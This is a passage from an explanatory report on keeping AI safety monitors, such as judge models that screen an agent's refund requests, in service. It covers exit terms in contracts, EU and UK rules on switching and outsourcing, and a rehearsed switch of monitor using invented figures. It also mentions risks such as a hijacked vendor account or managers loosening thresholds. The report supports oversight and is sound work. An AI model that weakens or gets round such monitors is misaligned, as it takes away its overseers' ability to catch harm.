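**Data formats.** The contract should list everything the company can export and in what format. The EU's Data Act requires cloud vendors to give customers such a list. Where no common standard exists, vendors must export the data in a structured, machine-readable format on request. They may withhold data about the internal workings of their service to protect trade secrets, as long as this doesn't impede switching vendors. The vendor of a monitor could therefore withhold the instructions given to the judge model. The judge's scores for past requests should count as the customer's data, but naming them in the contract is safer.

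A sample export before signing is the best test. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that the export can show which files, permissions, integrations or logs will need separate attention.

**Self-hosting.** If the company has the right to run the monitor on its own computers, it can keep using it after the hosted service closes. Unlike escrow, this requires no third party and avoids disputes over whether a release event has occurred, but the company must download each version while it is still available. The company has to negotiate this right itself, because the Data Act lets customers move their data to their own computers but doesn't require vendors to hand over software protected by intellectual property rights.

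**Notice.** Under the Data Act, a vendor can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The switching rules set no minimum notice for a vendor that wants to close. After the customer's notice period ends, the vendor has up to 30 days to complete the switch and must keep the service running during that time. If 30 days is technically impossible, the vendor can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the switching period once. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. Leaving by choice therefore takes about four months if the contract uses the full notice period.

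The travel company should separately require the vendor to give notice of a closure, with a notice period longer than the company needs to switch. It can find out how long switching takes by rehearsing. Several AI vendors have given between 45 and 92 days' notice. Even a good notice clause won't help much in a bankruptcy, because the vendor may be unable to pay its cloud bill for the whole notice period. Paying monthly instead of yearly limits how much money the company loses if that happens.

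Negotiations over the sale of a vendor are usually secret, so a start-up can't realistically promise to warn customers beforehand. It could promise to tell them within five days of the announcement, to keep the service running on the same terms for a year, and to let them leave early with a refund. The contract should also bar a new owner from using the customer's logs to develop its own models.

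DORA gives financial firms some of this protection. Their contracts must let them leave if a material change in the vendor's situation, which could include a sale, could affect the service. Firms must also check for conflicts of interest before signing. A bank would have an obvious conflict to consider if it used a testing tool owned by an AI developer to compare that developer's models with a competitor's.

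The Data Act requires vendors to give customers reasonable help with switching. Vendors can charge for this help at cost until 12 January 2027, after which it must be free. Nordqvist notes that customers may still have to pay their own engineers, pay both vendors during the change, and rebuild features that the new product lacks. Leaving a fixed-term contract early can also be expensive, since the Act allows proportionate termination penalties, according to Deloitte Legal.

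British insurers have gone further in planning for a vendor's collapse. In a 2019 review, the PRA praised plans that let the insurer hire the vendor's staff or step in and run the service itself. It also praised insurers that recognised how hard it would be to step in when a vendor serves many customers from one system. Hosted monitors are usually set up like this, so the travel company couldn't take over its own part without affecting the other customers.

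None of these terms would stop an attacker from taking over the vendor's release account. The contract can require the vendor to report an attack within 24 hours, but the company also needs something to switch to if it has to disconnect the monitor that day.

### Which rules are in force

Whether a buyer can rely on the law for any of this depends on who it is, where it operates and how it obtained the tool. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

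| Rule | Who must follow it | Does it cover an AI monitor? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Most financial firms in the EU | Yes if hosted; the exit duties apply only if it supports a critical or important function | Applies since January 2025 |
| SS2/21 | UK banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms | Yes, if the firm judges it material | In effect; updated in March 2026 |
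| EU Data Act, switching rules | Vendors of cloud services to customers in the EU | Yes if hosted; no if the customer runs it | Applies since September 2025 |
| US memorandum M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Probably, if the monitor itself uses AI | In effect since 2025 |
| US contract clause 552.239-7001 | Some federal contractors | Only if a language model processes government data | Proposal |
| EU model clauses for buying AI | Nobody; they are voluntary | If a public buyer chooses to use them | Available |

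DORA covers hosted monitors because it defines technology services broadly, as digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis. A bank would find it hard to argue that a monitor on an AI agent that makes payments doesn't support an important function, so it would probably need an exit strategy for that monitor. It might not need one for the same monitor on an agent that summarises meetings.

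If the exit duties apply, the bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its clients a worse service. It needs a documented plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the data, and the plan must be "sufficiently tested" and regularly reviewed. Article 30 also requires the contract to provide for the return of data in an accessible format if the vendor becomes insolvent or closes. A free open-source monitor usually has no service contract, so the contract rules don't help, but the bank still has to manage the risk.

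SS2/21 sets expectations rather than detailed rules, but it is more specific about sudden failure. For each material outsourcing arrangement, the PRA expects a separate plan for a "stressed exit", such as one after the vendor's insolvency. Firms should start planning before they sign, name possible replacements, and estimate the cost and time. They should also define a successful exit in measurable terms and test the plan as far as they reasonably can. The PRA accepts any method, such as bringing the service in-house or using a back-up vendor, as long as the firm's important services continue.

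Both regimes also require firms to keep registers of their technology suppliers. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026) extends reporting in Britain beyond outsourcing to all material third parties, and the FCA's *Operational incident and third party reporting* (2026) gives the start date as 18 March 2027. Supervisors may then be able to see whether many banks depend on the same small monitoring company. The registers are confidential and cover only finance, but nothing comparable seems to exist for AI developers.

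The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, confirms in *data processing service* that the Data Act covers software as a service, which includes most hosted monitors. The travel company could use the Act's switching rights if it bought the monitor as a customer in the EU. A free trial wouldn't carry those rights, because the Act exempts test versions provided for a limited time. DORA and SS2/21 don't apply because the company isn't a financial firm.

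The Data Act may soon protect customers of small vendors less, because the European Commission has proposed exempting small and medium-sized vendors from some of its switching rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the exemption would cover contracts made before 12 September 2025 but leave the limits on switching charges in place. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they still had to negotiate the final text with the other EU institutions, so the exemption isn't law yet.

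### What governments ask for when they buy AI

The US government tells its agencies to avoid depending on one AI vendor. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) also known as M-25-22, tells them to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability, meaning whether products can work together. The Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes the memorandum as covering a purchase from market research to the end of the contract, including protection against lock-in. But the memorandum binds agencies, not vendors, so an agency gets an exit right only if its staff put one in the contract.

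The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed a clause that would bind contractors directly. The first draft, in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. PilieroMazza, a law firm, explains that this version applies only where a large language model processes government data, with some exceptions, but places more detailed obligations on the contractors it covers. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), and there is no public sign that it has since taken effect. It mainly protects data, so even a final version might do little for an agency whose monitoring vendor closes.

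The EU's model clauses for public buyers, updated in March 2025, have a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. They deal mostly with how the system should work, including its risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A city that wants 90 days' notice of a closure would have to add that to the main contract.

### Why a monitor is harder to replace than a dashboard

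A dashboard displays measurements that exist independently of it, so if a new one shows 412 refunds and the payment records show 430, an engineer can see that something is wrong. But a monitor assesses whether each request is suspicious, and nobody may know the right answer until a customer or bank complains weeks later. Two good monitors may also flag different requests.

Much of an established monitor's value also comes from the customer's own work. Supervisors have learned which alerts to take seriously, and engineers have adjusted the thresholds after past mistakes. A new monitor starts without any of this. The company has to keep checking refunds while it switches monitors, whereas it could manage without a dashboard for a week.

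### A rehearsed switch

Suppose the travel company rehearses a switch while its old monitor still works. It collects 4,000 past requests for large refunds, 200 of them known to be fraudulent, and runs both monitors on all of them. It randomly splits the requests into two halves, each with 100 fraudulent and 1,900 honest requests. It uses the first half to choose a threshold for the new monitor and the second to check that choice. These figures are invented.

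| Requests used | Monitor and threshold | Frauds missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | Old, 0.80 | 10 | 57 |
| First half | New, 0.80 | 24 | 19 |
| First half | New, 0.65 | 11 | 61 |
| First half | New, 0.60 | 9 | 95 |
| Second half | Old, 0.80 | 11 | 55 |
| Second half | New, 0.65 | 14 | 58 |

Copying the old threshold would have more than doubled the number of missed frauds. A threshold of 0.60 misses the fewest frauds, but it flags 5% of honest requests instead of about 3%. With 500 honest requests a day, supervisors would handle 25 false alarms instead of 16, so the company chooses 0.65.

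The second half matters because a threshold tends to look slightly too good on the requests used to choose it. Here the new monitor misses 14 of the 100 frauds and the old one misses 11, so the company checks whether the difference could be chance. Both monitors catch 82 frauds, only the old one catches 7, only the new one catches 4, and neither catches the other 7. A paired comparison, like the one for evaluation updates, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5 fewer misses per 100 frauds with the new monitor to 9.5 more. The two may be equally good, but the new one could also be much worse. Halving the width of this interval would take four times as many known frauds, which the company may not have.

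The seven frauds that only the old monitor caught are quicker to read. An engineer finds that five involved refunds to gift vouchers, and that nobody had connected the payment-method field to the new monitor. Once the engineer connects it, the new monitor catches those five as well and misses only nine. Because the company used the second half to find this fault, it needs fresh requests for a fair final check.

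The company runs both monitors on live requests for two weeks, but only the old one can hold a refund. Supervisors check everything that either monitor flags, plus a random sample of what neither flags, to look for frauds that both miss. Finally, the company disconnects the old monitor for a day to see whether alerts still reach the right people and whether refunds stop if the new monitor fails.

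| Step | Days planned | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Export logs, labels and settings | 2 | 4 |
| Connect the new monitor | 5 | 9 |
| Label the past requests | 3 | 6 |
| Set and check the threshold | 2 | 3 |
| Run both monitors on live requests | 10 | 14 |
| Redirect alerts and disconnect the old monitor | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **23** | **38** |

If choosing a vendor and agreeing a contract took another 30 days, a real switch would take 68. Humanloop's 53 days' notice would have been too short for the company unless it had already chosen a replacement. The company now has a good reason to ask for 90 days' notice in its next contract.

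The rehearsal uses 22 days of engineers' time at £500 a day, six days of supervisors' time at £200, and two months of a second subscription. That comes to £16,200, about two thirds of what the company pays for the monitor in a year. The company might repeat the full rehearsal every two years and run only the export and the threshold test in between. If the vendor charges for copying data to a second cloud service while both are in use, the EU's Data Act limits the charge to the vendor's own costs, even after January 2027.

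### Whether demanding terms shut out small vendors

A start-up can lose a sale because it has nobody to answer a 200-question form. Suppose a monitoring company has five engineers and 20 customers, and each customer's questionnaires, audits and special terms take up ten days of engineers' time a year. That takes 200 days, or about 18% of the team's working time, away from work on the monitor. For a company with 500 engineers, the same 200 days would be about 0.2%. If every buyer demanded this much, oversight could end up with a few large security companies, or with the AI developers whose models need overseeing.

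There is some evidence that such rules are expensive, mostly from buyers. Firms that responded to the PRA's consultation argued that its reporting rules would cost small firms a lot, and that DORA had cost far more to implement than the PRA estimated for its own rules. The PRA simplified the rules but kept its method for estimating costs because nobody had supplied new figures. Nobody appears to have measured whether exit terms have driven small vendors of AI oversight tools out of the market.

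Small vendors may accept demanding terms that large ones refuse. The EU noted in DORA that financial firms often struggle to negotiate terms suited to the rules they must follow, partly because vendors sell the same standard service to many kinds of client. A start-up that wants a bank as a customer may agree to a year's notice, while a large cloud company may refuse to change its standard contract. A buyer that insists on strong exit terms could therefore end up with the smaller vendor.

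The choice also involves more than continuity:

| Source of the monitor | Continuity | Independence | Cost to the travel company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vendor | Most likely to close or be sold | Often good, unless one AI developer provides most of its income | £24,000 a year |
| Large security or cloud company | Unlikely to fail, but may drop the product | Good, unless it also sells or invests in AI models | Depends on the package; little room to negotiate |
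| The AI model's developer | Lasts as long as the developer supports the model | Poor, because the developer is checking its own product | Often included with the model |
| The travel company's own engineers | Depends on a few employees | Independent of vendors, but not of the company's managers | About £160,000 a year for two engineers |

Building the monitor in-house therefore makes sense mainly for large organisations. The risk remains, and the PRA warns firms not to assume that a service from another company in the same group is inherently less risky than one from outside. A manager under pressure to speed up refunds may also be able to order in-house engineers to loosen the monitor's thresholds.

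The developer's own filter can be a useful extra check, and it is the most tempting alternative because it may cost nothing more and needs no separate contract. But relying on it alone would leave the travel company with no outside evidence of how well the model or the filter works, and the company would lose both if the developer cut it off.

Much of the burden on small vendors comes from paperwork that does little to make them replaceable. A tested export, a right to keep using the software and a promise of notice are fairly cheap for a vendor to provide, and the buyer pays for most of the rehearsal. Long questionnaires and separate audits cost the vendor much more. Buyers can reduce this work by sharing audits, which the PRA allows. In the earlier example, a shared 15-day audit, plus a day for each customer, would reduce the total from 200 days to 35. The Commission's standard clauses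 for cloud contracts could also reduce legal fees. They are voluntary, and buyers can use them separately or as a set, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *standard contractual clauses (SCCs)*.

Buyers can also ask for less when the risk is low. DORA requires financial firms to manage each supplier in proportion to how much they depend on it. The travel company might ask a dashboard vendor only for exports and 30 days' notice, and keep the full list of terms for the refund monitor. Exempting vendors because they are small, as the Commission has proposed for older contracts, is harder to justify. It would save those vendors money, but it would weaken rights that their customers are especially likely to need.

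Companies that use the same tool could pay for its maintenance directly if there are many of them. If 40 customers each added £2,000 a year, they could fund another engineer at £80,000. This could prevent a closure, which no exit clause can do. But each customer would benefit even if it didn't pay, so some would probably leave it to the others. The funding agreement should also require the vendor to hire a second person who can repair the tool, since public funding in Germany increased the work done on projects without clearly increasing the number of contributors.

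A second supplier makes most sense for the few tools at the top of the ranking. The travel company could send a tenth of its refund requests to another monitor all year. If that took £200 and a day of an engineer's time each month, it would cost £8,400 a year. The contract, the connections and a rough threshold would already be in place, so the company could switch within days. The second monitor would receive only a tenth of the frauds, though, so the company would still need to test it on past cases. It should also check that the two monitors don't share a cloud provider or judge model. This also helps small vendors, because a buyer with a working replacement can more safely choose a start-up as its main supplier.
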